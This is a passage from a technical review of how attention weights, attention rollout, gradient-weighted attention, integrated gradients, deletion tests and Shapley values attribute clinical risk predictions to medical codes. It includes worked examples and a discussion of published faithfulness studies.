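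Brunner and colleagues propose a partial remedy called "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In the example above, both sets of weights reduce to 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. This removes the ambiguity, but the numbers no longer sum to 1, and in larger cases some can be negative. In BERT, effective and ordinary attention were identical for passages under 64 tokens and diverged as the passages got longer. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant, "efficient attention", whose values again form a probability distribution. Neither version shows whether a code raised or lowered the risk.

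### RETAIN's contribution formula

RETAIN, a recurrent model introduced by Choi and colleagues in 2016, avoids most of these problems by design. It keeps the path from a code to the prediction simple and puts the complexity into the weights applied along that path.

Each code *k* has an embedding *e*ₖ, and the vector *v*ⱼ for visit *j* is the sum of the embeddings of its codes. Two recurrent networks then process the visits from the latest to the earliest. One gives each visit a score, and softmax turns the scores into visit weights α, which sum to 1. The other gives each visit a vector of feature weights β, with one number between −1 and 1 for every entry of *v*ⱼ. The model multiplies these together and adds up the visits:

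*c* = α₁(β₁ ⊙ *v*₁) + α₂(β₂ ⊙ *v*₂) + … + αₙ(βₙ ⊙ *v*ₙ)

The symbol ⊙ means that matching entries are multiplied. For heart failure, the last step combines *c* with a learned vector *w* and a constant *b*:

log-odds of heart failure = *w* · *c* + *b*

The log-odds are the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted risk. Once α and β are known, everything else is multiplication and addition, so the log-odds split into one term for each code at each visit:

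contribution of code *k* at visit *j* = αⱼ × [*w* · (βⱼ ⊙ *e*ₖ)]

These contributions and *b* add up exactly to the log-odds. (If the input is a measured value instead of a code that is simply present, the formula also multiplies by that value.)

Two occurrences of E11.9 have the same *e*ₖ and the same *w*, but α and β are specific to the visit, so the code's contribution can differ between visits, even in sign. Suppose the embedding of E11.9 is (1, 1) and *w* is (1, −1). Then the effect, which is the term in square brackets, is the first entry of β minus the second.

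| | Visit A | Visit B |
|---|---|---|
| Visit weight α | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Feature weights β | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Effect before weighting | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Contribution | +0.10 | −0.06 |

Visit B has three times the attention of visit A, yet diabetes at visit B lowers the risk. If the rest of the record put the log-odds at −1.5, a risk of 18.2%, the occurrence at visit A alone would raise the risk to 19.8%, and the one at visit B alone would lower it to 17.4%. An explanation based on α would rank visit B first without showing that diabetes lowers the risk there. Choi and colleagues similarly write that α reveals which visit was influential "but not why". They also trained a version with visit weights only, which predicted heart failure as well as the full model but could not separate the codes within a visit.

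Context affects a RETAIN contribution through α and β. The networks process the visits from last to first, so β for a visit depends on that visit and later ones. Earlier visits can affect its contributions only through α, because the α values must sum to 1 across all visits. A diabetes code from three years ago can therefore get a new contribution after each new visit, although the old visit has not changed. The basic model doesn't use dates, so it accounts only for the order of the visits, not the time between them.

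Choi and colleagues demonstrate the effect on one patient with heart failure from their test data, supplied by the Californian health system Sutter Health. The patient had skin problems for some time and then developed an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. RETAIN predicted a 24.7% risk of heart failure, with small contributions from the skin codes and large ones from the recent heart codes. The researchers then reversed the order of the visits. The heart codes, now at the start of the record, still contributed positively, but less, and the predicted risk fell to 9.0%. The codes were the same in both cases, so the entire difference comes from α and β.

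In another test, the researchers added codes for two drugs that treat an irregular heartbeat, and the risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. Both drugs had negative contributions, and the positive contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank. The formula treats α and β as fixed when it assigns contributions, but adding a drug code changes them, so part of the drugs' effect appears as smaller contributions from the diagnoses. Although the formula splits the log-odds exactly, a code's contribution is not the amount by which deleting that code would change the risk.

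RETAIN was about as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network in 2016, but Du and colleagues describe it as less accurate than newer models. *RASPER* (Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, 2026) still uses it to summarise a patient's codes for a language model that also takes in discharge notes. The formula can't divide that system's prediction among the codes, because the language model transforms RETAIN's output in ways that don't separate into one term per code.

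### Attention rollout

The same obstacle exists in every transformer, since each layer transforms vectors that earlier layers have mixed. Attention rollout is a way to trace the mixing back to the original codes. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another, and follow every route through the layers. The calculation has four steps:

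1. Average the attention weights over the heads in each layer, which gives one table *A* per layer.
2. Replace each table with 0.5*A* + 0.5*I*, where *I* is a table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. This represents the residual path by assuming that half of each vector stays where it is.
3. Multiply the tables of all layers together, with the last layer on the left.
4. Take the row of the token from which the model makes its prediction.

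For example, a two-layer model might process a record with an opening marker, diabetes and a heart attack. The table shows the average attention weights that each token gives. The second layer needs only the marker's row because the model makes its prediction from the marker.

| Layer and token giving attention | To marker | To diabetes | To heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, marker | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
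| Layer 1, diabetes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1, heart attack | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, marker | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In the last layer, diabetes has three times the weight of the heart attack. After step 2, the marker's row in layer 2 becomes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Information about the heart attack can reach the marker along three routes, through the first-layer vectors of the marker, diabetes and the heart attack itself:

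0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.33

The same sum for diabetes is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.29

so the heart attack now ranks first. Most of what the diabetes position took in during the first layer came from the heart attack, and rollout gives the heart attack credit for it.

A code's rollout score therefore depends on the attention weights in every layer, including those between other codes, and on everything that influences those weights, such as competing codes, age and timing. Record length also affects the score, because the scores sum to 1. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout is biased toward the start of the sequence in models whose tokens can attend only to earlier events. In such a model, an early diabetes code would score higher partly because more tokens can attend to it.

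Rollout ignores the value vectors and the small networks between attention steps, and the factor of 0.5 is an assumption. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the result as a description of how attention spreads, not of what happens to the model's vectors. More importantly for medicine, rollout takes no account of the outcome. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that its result is the same for every class a model can predict. Rollout also adds up positive and negative influences that should cancel out.

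The rollout function in PyHealth, an open-source toolkit for health-record models, lets the user specify a target outcome but ignores it, so users may not realize that the scores aren't specific to that outcome. The documentation clearly states that the target is ignored, but also recommends the method for "understanding which medical codes drove a particular prediction". That overstates what the method can do, because two predictions made from the same attention weights always get the same scores. When the model's attention works on whole visits, PyHealth also copies each visit's score to all the codes in it, so E11.9 and a sprained ankle from the same visit look equally important.

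### Gradient-weighted attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine each attention weight with its gradient to relate the attribution to a chosen outcome. The gradient measures how much the output for that outcome would rise or fall if the weight increased slightly. It depends on the value vector that the weight multiplies and on how later layers use the result, so it supplies much of the information that the weight lacks.

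The method first runs the model on the record and stores all the attention weights. It then works backwards from the chosen output to find the gradient of every weight. In each layer, it multiplies weights by gradients, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

*B* = average over heads of max(0, gradient × weight)

A relevance table *R* keeps track of how much each original token matters to each position. It starts as *I*, because every token initially represents only itself. Each layer then updates it:

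*R* ← *R* + *BR*

The *R* term carries the earlier relevance along the residual path, and the *BR* term adds the relevance that comes through attention. The scores for the codes are in the row for the token used for the prediction. A 2020 version of the method replaces the raw attention weights with relevance scores that it passes back through every layer. PyHealth uses the simpler 2021 rule.

In this method, a code's score can differ between patients because its attention weights differ, or because the other codes change how the output responds to those weights, which changes the gradients. The 78-year-old's diabetes code could receive as much attention as the 52-year-old's and still score lower if diabetes adds little to the prediction given his heart attack.

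Setting negative products to zero is a drawback when codes can lower the risk. Suppose E11.9 has a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of +0.2 in one head, and a weight of 0.3 and a gradient of −0.4 in another. The products are +0.10 and −0.12, which average −0.01. Setting the negative product to zero changes the average to +0.05, so a code with a slight lowering effect appears to support the prediction. If all the products for a code are negative, its direct score is zero, the same as for a code that has no effect. This is a serious loss of information for a drug that lowers the predicted risk. By the definition used here, gradient-weighted attention gives an attribution for a specific outcome but not a signed contribution.

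The method may still do very well at finding the codes that push a prediction up. Fan and colleagues found it the most faithful of six methods in their tests on hospital data.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients does give signed contributions, and it doesn't need attention weights at all. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the actual input *x* with a baseline *x*′, which stands for the absence of information. The contribution of input *i* is

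IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] d*t*

where *F* is the model's output. The number *t* runs from 0 to 1 and moves the whole input in a straight line from the baseline to the actual record. At each point, the gradient shows how sensitive the output is to input *i*. The integral averages these gradients, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the total change in that input. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a few dozen to a few hundred points along the line.

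The contributions add up to the difference from the baseline prediction, a property called completeness:

IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)

Attention weights, by contrast, sum to 1 whether the predicted risk is 2% or 80%.

Completeness does not make a code's contribution constant. Suppose a very simple model predicts

risk = 0.05 + 0.10*D* + 0.20*H* − 0.08*DH*

where *D* is 1 if the patient has diabetes, *H* is 1 if the patient has had a heart attack, and both are 0 in the baseline. The last term means that the two conditions together add less than the sum of their separate effects. For a patient with diabetes alone, the risk is 0.15 and diabetes contributes 0.10. For a patient with both, the risk is 0.27. As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the gradient for diabetes falls from 0.10 to 0.02, and its average is 0.06. The heart attack contributes 0.16. The two contributions add up to 0.22, exactly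 the difference between 0.27 and the baseline of 0.05, but diabetes has lost 0.04 because of its context. The model is the same for both patients, and neither explanation is wrong.

Deleting diabetes from the second patient's record would lower the risk from 0.27 to 0.25, a contribution of 0.02, whereas integrated gradients gives 0.06 for the same code in the same patient. Shapley values can give yet another answer in some models. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients credits the first input with the whole increase in the output, while the Shapley method splits it equally between the two. These researchers concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

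Following the whole path takes much more computation than finding the gradient at the actual record, but it captures effects that have leveled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, as if the input didn't matter. Along the path from 0 to 2, the average gradient is 0.5, so the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full increase. Similarly, a very sick patient's predicted risk may already be so high that one more serious diagnosis no longer raises it. Gradient-weighted attention uses gradients only at the actual record, so it can miss the code for such a diagnosis.

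Du and colleagues chose integrated gradients for BERT-LER instead of the attention scores they criticise in TransformEHR. Integrated gradients follows a path from a baseline to the real input. A medical code can't be half present, so the path runs through the embeddings, from all zeros to the code's real embedding. The method calculates a contribution for each number in the embedding, and the code's score is the sum of these contributions. For a laboratory test, the score covers the test and its result together. They preferred integrated gradients to deleting codes one by one because its number of model runs doesn't increase with the length of the record.

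How a model encodes context determines which parts of it get a score. BERT-LER has a separate token for the patient's age, so age gets its own contribution. Time between events has no token and enters through the attention calculation, so it can change every code's contribution without receiving one itself. In BEHRT, age is part of the vector for each diagnosis. If a developer applied integrated gradients to that combined vector, the score for E11.9 at age 78 would include the effect of being 78. Splitting the vector into its disease, age, position and segment parts would avoid this, since each part can have its own contribution.

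The baseline is also a weak point. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing one with a prediction near zero, so that the contributions explain the prediction itself. But a record of zero embeddings doesn't correspond to any real patient, and neither do the points between it and the actual record. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may not mean much.

One advantage of integrated gradients over attention is that it gives the same contributions for two networks whose outputs match on every possible input, because it depends only on how the output responds to the input. Attention weights can rank a patient's codes differently in two such networks. But retrained copies of a health-record model rarely agree on every prediction, so even their integrated gradients can differ for the same record.

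## Tests of whether attention explains a prediction

A heavily weighted code can have little effect on a prediction, but the formulas don't show how often this happens in trained models. To find out, researchers alter the attention weights or delete part of the input and measure how much the prediction changes.

### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested this on recurrent networks with a single attention layer, mostly trained on ordinary text. Two medical datasets came from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. In one, the network predicted from a discharge summary whether the patient had a diabetes code, and in the other, whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic.

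"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) kept a trained network's parameters fixed and changed only the attention weights for each document. One experiment shuffled the weights at random. Another searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the output was the same. The paper reports many such cases in every dataset.

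Diabetes was a partial exception, because changing the attention weights usually changed the output when the network had predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in the summary clearly indicate the diagnosis, so the prediction gets worse when those words receive less weight.

They also compared how attention and gradients ranked the words, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.38 for the diabetic patients, but rose to 0.68 in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from mixing information from different words before the network weights them.

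Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a document's largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the network still chose the same topic or review rating. In their main model, 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, kept their class both when the largest weight was removed and when a random one was.

Serrano and Smith next removed attention weights in ranked order, highest first, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the number of documents where ranking by gradients needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where ranking by attention did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They did not test self-attention, which transformers use.

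Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no trained network had produced Jain and Wallace's substitute attention weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learns jointly with the rest of the model and that must work for all documents, whereas the search could pick new weights for each document. They also argued that attention provides one of several possible explanations, so finding another doesn't make the first one false.

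"Attention is not not Explanation" argues that a fair test starts by checking whether the network needs attention at all. The paper compared F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms, before and after forcing all the weights to be equal. F1 dropped from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. Rearranging the weights proves little if the network barely uses them. The paper also measured how much the weights change when the same network is trained again, which is a separate check on any attribution.

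Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to copy the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible, with partial success. On the diabetes task, one such network matched the original F1 of 0.775, although its weights differed from the original's by, on average, more than half the maximum possible distance. The alternative weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, but they came from complete, trained networks.

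Wiegreffe and Pinter last tested whether the alternative attention weights were useful in a different network. They gave fixed weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On diabetes, it reached an F1 of 0.753 with the original attention weights, 0.503 with the alternative weights, and 0.404 with equal weights. They conclude that the original weights capture something real about which words matter. The diabetes result supports this less strongly than the scores suggest, because the alternative weights came from a more extreme network whose own F1 had fallen to 0.690. On anaemia, the alternative weights worked just as well as the originals. The film reviews support the conclusion better, because the alternative network predicted as well as the original, yet its weights gave much worse results in the simple network.

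Both sides found that different attention weights can accompany the same predictions, and they differ mainly on whether an explanation has to be unique. Either way, this is a practical problem for a doctor reading one patient's chart, because two equally accurate networks could give the most weight to different diagnoses. Seven years later, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

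### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Rearranging weights tests attention only. To compare attention with other kinds of attribution, researchers need a test that works for any ranking of the inputs. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, proposed two measures that have since become standard. Let *f*(*x*) be the prediction for the whole record and *r* the codes that an explanation selects as important:

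comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the prediction should fall when the important codes are removed. Sufficiency should be low, because a low value means that those codes are enough to reproduce the prediction. In the original version, *f* is the probability of the class the model predicts. For a disease model, it can be the predicted risk.

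Suppose a record contains a heart attack, type 2 diabetes, long-term insulin use and a sprained ankle. The model starts from a risk of 0.05. It adds 0.18 for the heart attack and 0.08 if the record contains diabetes, insulin or both. It adds nothing for the sprained ankle, so the predicted risk is 0.31. The table gives scores for three explanations of that prediction.

| Codes selected | Risk without them | Comprehensiveness | Risk with only them | Sufficiency |
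|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, diabetes | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Diabetes, insulin | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Diabetes | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The first explanation is the best of the three. The last row shows a weakness of the method. Deleting the diabetes code alone doesn't change the predicted risk, because the insulin code carries the same information, and deleting only the insulin code wouldn't change it either. Deleting both lowers the predicted risk by 0.08. A comprehensiveness of zero can therefore mean that the model ignores a code or that another code can replace it.

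An attribution method scores every code rather than selecting a set, so someone has to choose a cutoff. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. In a hospital record of median length, the top 1% is about three tokens. DeYoung and colleagues also score random rankings for comparison, because deleting any half of a record will usually change the prediction.

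In all seven text datasets, attention had lower comprehensiveness than both gradients and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered copies of the input. On one fact-checking dataset, attention scored 0.037, hardly better than the 0.034 for a random ranking, while LIME scored 0.212. Yet attention often agreed better with the passages that human readers had marked as evidence, so it was more plausible than faithful. For five of the datasets, the attention layer processed text that had already passed through BERT, a transformer, but the weights tested were not BERT's own.

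### A comparison on hospital records

Fan and colleagues applied both measures to models trained on diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. The models predicted death, length of stay, or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. For each of these three tasks, they trained a transformer, a recurrent network called StageNet, and a version of StageNet with an added attention layer, which gave nine pairs of model and task.

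They compared six attribution methods on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples. Integrated gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, are general methods. DeepLIFT passes the difference from a baseline record back through the network layer by layer. GIM adjusts gradients for the tendency of some parts of a network to compensate when others change. The sixth was the gradient-weighted attention of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which works only in models with attention and so could compete in only six of the nine pairs. Each method received a combined score:

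score = comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

In the example above, the heart attack and diabetes together would score 0.18, diabetes and insulin 0.07, and diabetes alone 0. The next table shows the number of pairs in which each method scored higher than a random ranking and higher than integrated gradients.

| Method | Beat random ranking | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
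| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than random rankings in three of nine pairs, which is worrying because developers use both to explain clinical models. All three of the DeepLIFT cases were in models with attention. LIME was also slow, taking an estimated 64 hours to explain all the mortality predictions. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

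Fan and colleagues conclude that gradient-weighted attention is the most faithful and most efficient of the methods. The speed advantage is clear, but the lead in faithfulness over integrated gradients could be luck. If the two methods were equally good, gradient-weighted attention would still win four or more of six comparisons about a third of the time. Counting wins also ignores their size, and integrated gradients usually lost narrowly. I am more confident in the wins over random rankings, which held in every comparison.

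The transformer also predicted length of stay poorly, with an accuracy of 0.24, against 0.59 for StageNet and 0.58 for StageNet with attention. Fan and colleagues blame this low accuracy for the one case in which gradient-weighted attention did badly. But it can't fully explain the results, because the method did worse than integrated gradients in two pairs, and only one of them can be the length-of-stay transformer. In any case, a faithful method should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one.

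All of the study's evidence for attention concerns weights multiplied by gradients. It did not test raw attention weights, so a developer who uses last-layer attention to shade a patient's record can't cite these results in support.

The closest comparison that includes raw attention comes from medical imaging. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They removed parts of each image in order of importance, as ranked by each method, and averaged the model's confidence across the removals. A lower score means a better ranking. Random removal scored 0.512, last-layer attention 0.407 and attention rollout 0.413. A method that combines rollout with gradients scored 0.336.

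Raw attention was better than chance but clearly worse than attention combined with gradients. When the researchers averaged the gradient-based maps over all three diagnoses, so that the maps were no longer specific to one diagnosis, the score rose to 0.409 and the advantage disappeared. Gradients seem to help mainly by linking attention to a particular outcome. Adding one more method to Fan and colleagues' setup could show whether the same holds for medical codes.

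### Masking the most attended variables

One recent study of clinical data did test raw attention weights, and they passed. In *CVTA* (cross-variable temporal attention), Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) built a model that forecasts the next value of measurements such as heart rate and creatinine. Using data on 37 variables from intensive-care patients, they set the three largest attention weights for each forecast to zero and rescaled the rest, as Serrano and Smith had done. They then did the same with the three smallest.

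Masking the three most attended variables raised the mean squared error, initially about 0.002, by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420). Masking the three least attended variables barely changed it (−0.0000112). The effect varied widely between variables. The error for oxygen saturation rose about 130-fold, while the error for troponin I, a marker of heart damage, rose by less than a fifth.

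Joshi and Hauskrecht take this as evidence that the weights are faithful. It does show that the heavily weighted variables matter more than the lightly weighted ones. But the test is weak, because a variable with almost no weight adds almost nothing to the mixture, so removing it was unlikely to change the prediction much. A harder test would have compared the result with masking three random variables, or the top three by gradient. Attention did worse than gradients in Serrano and Smith's experiments.

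The model forecasts a value by adding a correction to the last measurement, and masking affects only the correction. If masking had merely removed useful information, the forecast should have stayed fairly close to the last measurement. The 130-fold increase in error suggests that the rescaled weights produced badly wrong corrections, perhaps because the model was never trained on such mixtures.

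Even if CVTA's attention weights are faithful, there are reasons not to expect the same of BEHRT or Med-BERT. CVTA gives each variable one fixed slot, which holds its latest value, its recent trend and the time since it was last measured. It applies attention separately to the values and the trends, then adds the results, so each weight applies to information about a single variable. In the later layers of code-based transformers like BEHRT and Med-BERT, each weight applies to a mixture of information from different codes. Jain and Wallace (and later Serrano and Smith) found that attention agreed better with other measures of importance when inputs had not been mixed beforehand, so CVTA's good result is consistent with what we would expect from their experiments.

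The weights in CVTA also depend on much less of the patient's record than those in a transformer for medical codes, where the weight on E11.9 can change with any other diagnosis in the record. CVTA computes the query from the identity of the variable being forecast, and the keys from the time since each variable was last measured and whether it was measured at all. A creatinine of 1 and a creatinine of 9 therefore get the same weight if the timing is the same.

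CVTA also has no equivalent of a dozen occurrences of the diabetes code sharing the attention, because it keeps only the latest value and a slope for each variable. It forecasts a number a few hours ahead, often from recent values of the same variable, whereas a disease model may have to combine weak evidence from years of visits. The masking experiment would be easy to run on a disease model, and worth running.

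### Records that no patient would have

A deletion test can create a record that hardly any real patient would have, such as one with E11.9 deleted but the insulin, the glucose tests and the eye examinations for diabetic damage left in. The model may not have been trained on anything like it, so its prediction may change because the record is unusual rather than because diabetes mattered.

Med-BERT's heart-failure task is an extreme case because every patient in it has diabetes. Deleting all diabetes codes from a patient's record produces an input that could not have been in the heart-failure training data, though the model would still return a prediction for it.

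The results also depend on how parts of the input are deleted. In the MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues first blacked out the removed areas, and all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as random removal at 0.355. When they blocked the transformer from attending to those areas instead, the best methods scored 0.336 and random removal scored 0.512. The first test alone could have suggested that none of the explanations was useful. The researchers attribute its results to the unnatural images and recommend blocking attention.

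An analyst can remove a medical code by dropping its token, replacing it with a blank or blocking attention to it. Each option has side effects. Dropping the only code in a visit may delete the visit, which changes the visit count and perhaps the positions of later visits. The "hidden" token from BEHRT's first training stage is a replacement the model has seen before, but that stage also trained the model to guess the missing code from its surroundings. Jin and colleagues describe methods for images that fill a removed area with plausible content. The equivalent for records would be to insert a likely diagnosis, but if the removed code was diabetes and the record still shows insulin and glucose tests, the most likely diagnosis is often diabetes again.

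*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that developers can exploit the strangeness of altered inputs by making a model behave normally on intact texts and differently on texts with deletions. On one dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65 with no change in F1. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but it shows that high scores on these measures don't guarantee a good explanation.

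Even with better deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would measure only how well an explanation fits one record at a time, so a code need not have the same score in two records. In the simple model used earlier to illustrate integrated gradients, deleting diabetes lowers the risk by 0.10 for a patient with diabetes alone and by 0.02 for a patient who has also had a heart attack. An explanation that ranks diabetes first for one patient and last for the other is faithful in both cases. A method could score best in every comparison in Fan and colleagues' study and still give E11.9 a different score in every patient.

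### Deleting one code from many records

To learn how a model uses diabetes, one has to follow the same code through many patients. A suitable test takes a trained model *f*, a code *c* and a large sample of records that contain the code. For each record *x*ᵢ, it computes the change

Δᵢ = *f*(*x*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*ᵢ without *c*)

Δ is positive when the code raised the predicted risk in that record and negative when it lowered it. Unlike an attention weight, Δ has a sign and a unit, so a value of 0.02 means an increase of two percentage points in predicted risk, regardless of the record's length.

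The result of the test is the full distribution of these changes. Suppose the simple model above is applied to 100 patients with diabetes, 30 of whom have had a heart attack. Δ is 0.10 for the 70 patients without a heart attack and 0.02 for the other 30. The average is 0.076, which is not the value for any patient. A report should therefore give at least the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the share of records in which the code lowered the risk. In this example, whether a patient has had a heart attack explains all of the variation. In a real model, age, number of visits and other diagnoses would each explain some of it.

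To check whether attention is informative about differences between patients, the analyst can use the same data to plot each record's attention weight on E11.9 against its Δ. If the weight is high where diabetes has a large effect and low where it has a small one, there is some basis for comparing weights between patients. If the weight falls in longer records while Δ stays the same, the comparison mostly reflects record length. Neither Fan and colleagues' study nor the CVTA test can distinguish these cases, because both evaluate a ranking within one record or forecast at a time.

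A few choices affect the answer, and a report should state them:

- **One occurrence or all of them.** Deleting one of the 78-year-old's dozen diabetes codes will probably change little, because eleven remain. Deleting all twelve measures what the diagnosis contributes as a whole.
- **One code or a group.** A record with E11.9 may also contain E11.65, type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar. Deleting both, and then the insulin codes as well, shows how much of the effect other codes were covering.
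- **A comparison deletion.** Removing any code shortens the record and redistributes attention. Deleting an unrelated code from the same records shows how much the prediction moves for that reason alone.
- **The scale.** If a code adds 0.5 to the log-odds in every patient, deleting it lowers a risk of 0.50 to 0.38 but a risk of 0.05 only to 0.03. Much of the spread in Δ can come from patients' different starting risks, so it helps to report log-odds too.

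Testing the effect of deleting a single code takes only two model runs per record, one with the code and one without. For 10,000 patients that makes 20,000 runs, far fewer than integrated gradients would need with the 50 steps that Fan and colleagues used. Du and colleagues avoided deletion because of the computation it requires. Their objection is fair when every code is deleted in turn, since that takes up to 513 runs for a record of 512 tokens.

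The test also has the problem of unnatural records, and it measures how the model responds to a missing code, not what would happen to a patient without diabetes. Within those limits, it isolates the effect of context, because the model is the same for every record and none of the variation between records can come from training.

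## Variation from clinical context and variation from training

The deletion test compares one code across many records while the trained model stays fixed. But hospitals update their models, and training is partly random, so the explanation of an unchanged record can also change.

Suppose E11.9, the code for type 2 diabetes without complications, ranks first in a patient's explanation in March and tenth in September. If she had a heart attack in between, the new diagnosis may have received some of the attention weight that previously went to diabetes. If the hospital replaced the model over the summer, the ranking may have changed even though her health did not. The two rankings alone don't show which happened.

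Let *A*(*x*, *m*) be the attribution of E11.9 in record *x* under trained copy *m* of a model. Context dependence is the variation in *A* across records for a fixed *m*, and retraining instability is the variation in *A* across trained copies for a fixed *x*.

Variation with clinical context can be correct, as it was when diabetes added ten percentage points to one patient's predicted risk and only two to another's. It can also be an artefact, as when softmax spreads the attention over a longer record. Variation between retrained copies of a model gives a clinician no information about the patient, because the patient is the same for every copy. It is useful only as a warning that the score depends on which copy the hospital happened to install.

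Published examples usually come from a single trained model. *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network*, for instance, lists the most attended features for two patients. NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, comes first for both, with a weight of 0.114 for one and 0.192 for the other. Diabetes is on only one patient's list, with a weight of 0.028. Before looking for a clinical reason for these differences, we would need to know whether they recur when the same network is retrained.

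### Shapley values and interacting codes

Attributions depend partly on context whatever method a developer uses. Shapley values are a clear example because they follow a fixed rule for dividing a prediction among the codes. In game theory, where the rule comes from, it divides a payoff among players who earned it together.

Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the codes in the set *S* are present. To find the Shapley value of a code, start with an empty record, add the patient's codes one at a time, and note how much the output changes when the code in question joins. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average. For a record with *n* codes, the formula is

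φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other codes, and |*S*| is the number of codes in it. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the codes in which exactly the codes in *S* come before code *i*.

Consider a model with two codes, A and B, whose output is a score that can be negative, like log-odds.

| Codes present | Output |
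|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A alone | +1 |
| B alone | 0 |
| A and B | −3 |

For a patient with A but not B, there is only one code to add. The output goes from 0 to +1, so A's Shapley value is +1. A patient with both codes has two possible orders:

| Order | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | +1 | −4 |
| B, then A | −3 | 0 |
| Average | −1 | −2 |

A's Shapley value is now −1. The same code in the same model raises one patient's score and lowers the other's, and both values are correct. The second patient's two values add up to −3, which is the difference between the model's output for that patient and its output for an empty record.

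Other methods also give A different signs in the two patients. Integrated gradients, applied to the formula *A* − 4*AB* that produces these outputs, gives A +1 in the first patient and −1 in the second. Deleting A lowers the output by 1 in the first patient and raises it by 3 in the second. If A were given a constant value of +1, B would have to be −4 in the second patient for the total to be correct. But B has no effect alone, so its value would then depend on whether A is present.

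Choosing another reference changes the Shapley values but not the difference between the two patients. Suppose the analyst compares each patient with a population in which nobody has A and half the people have B. Whenever B has not yet been set to the patient's own value, the model's output is averaged over that population. A's Shapley value becomes 0 in the patient without B and −2 in the patient with B. The difference is still 2, but A no longer appears to raise either patient's score.

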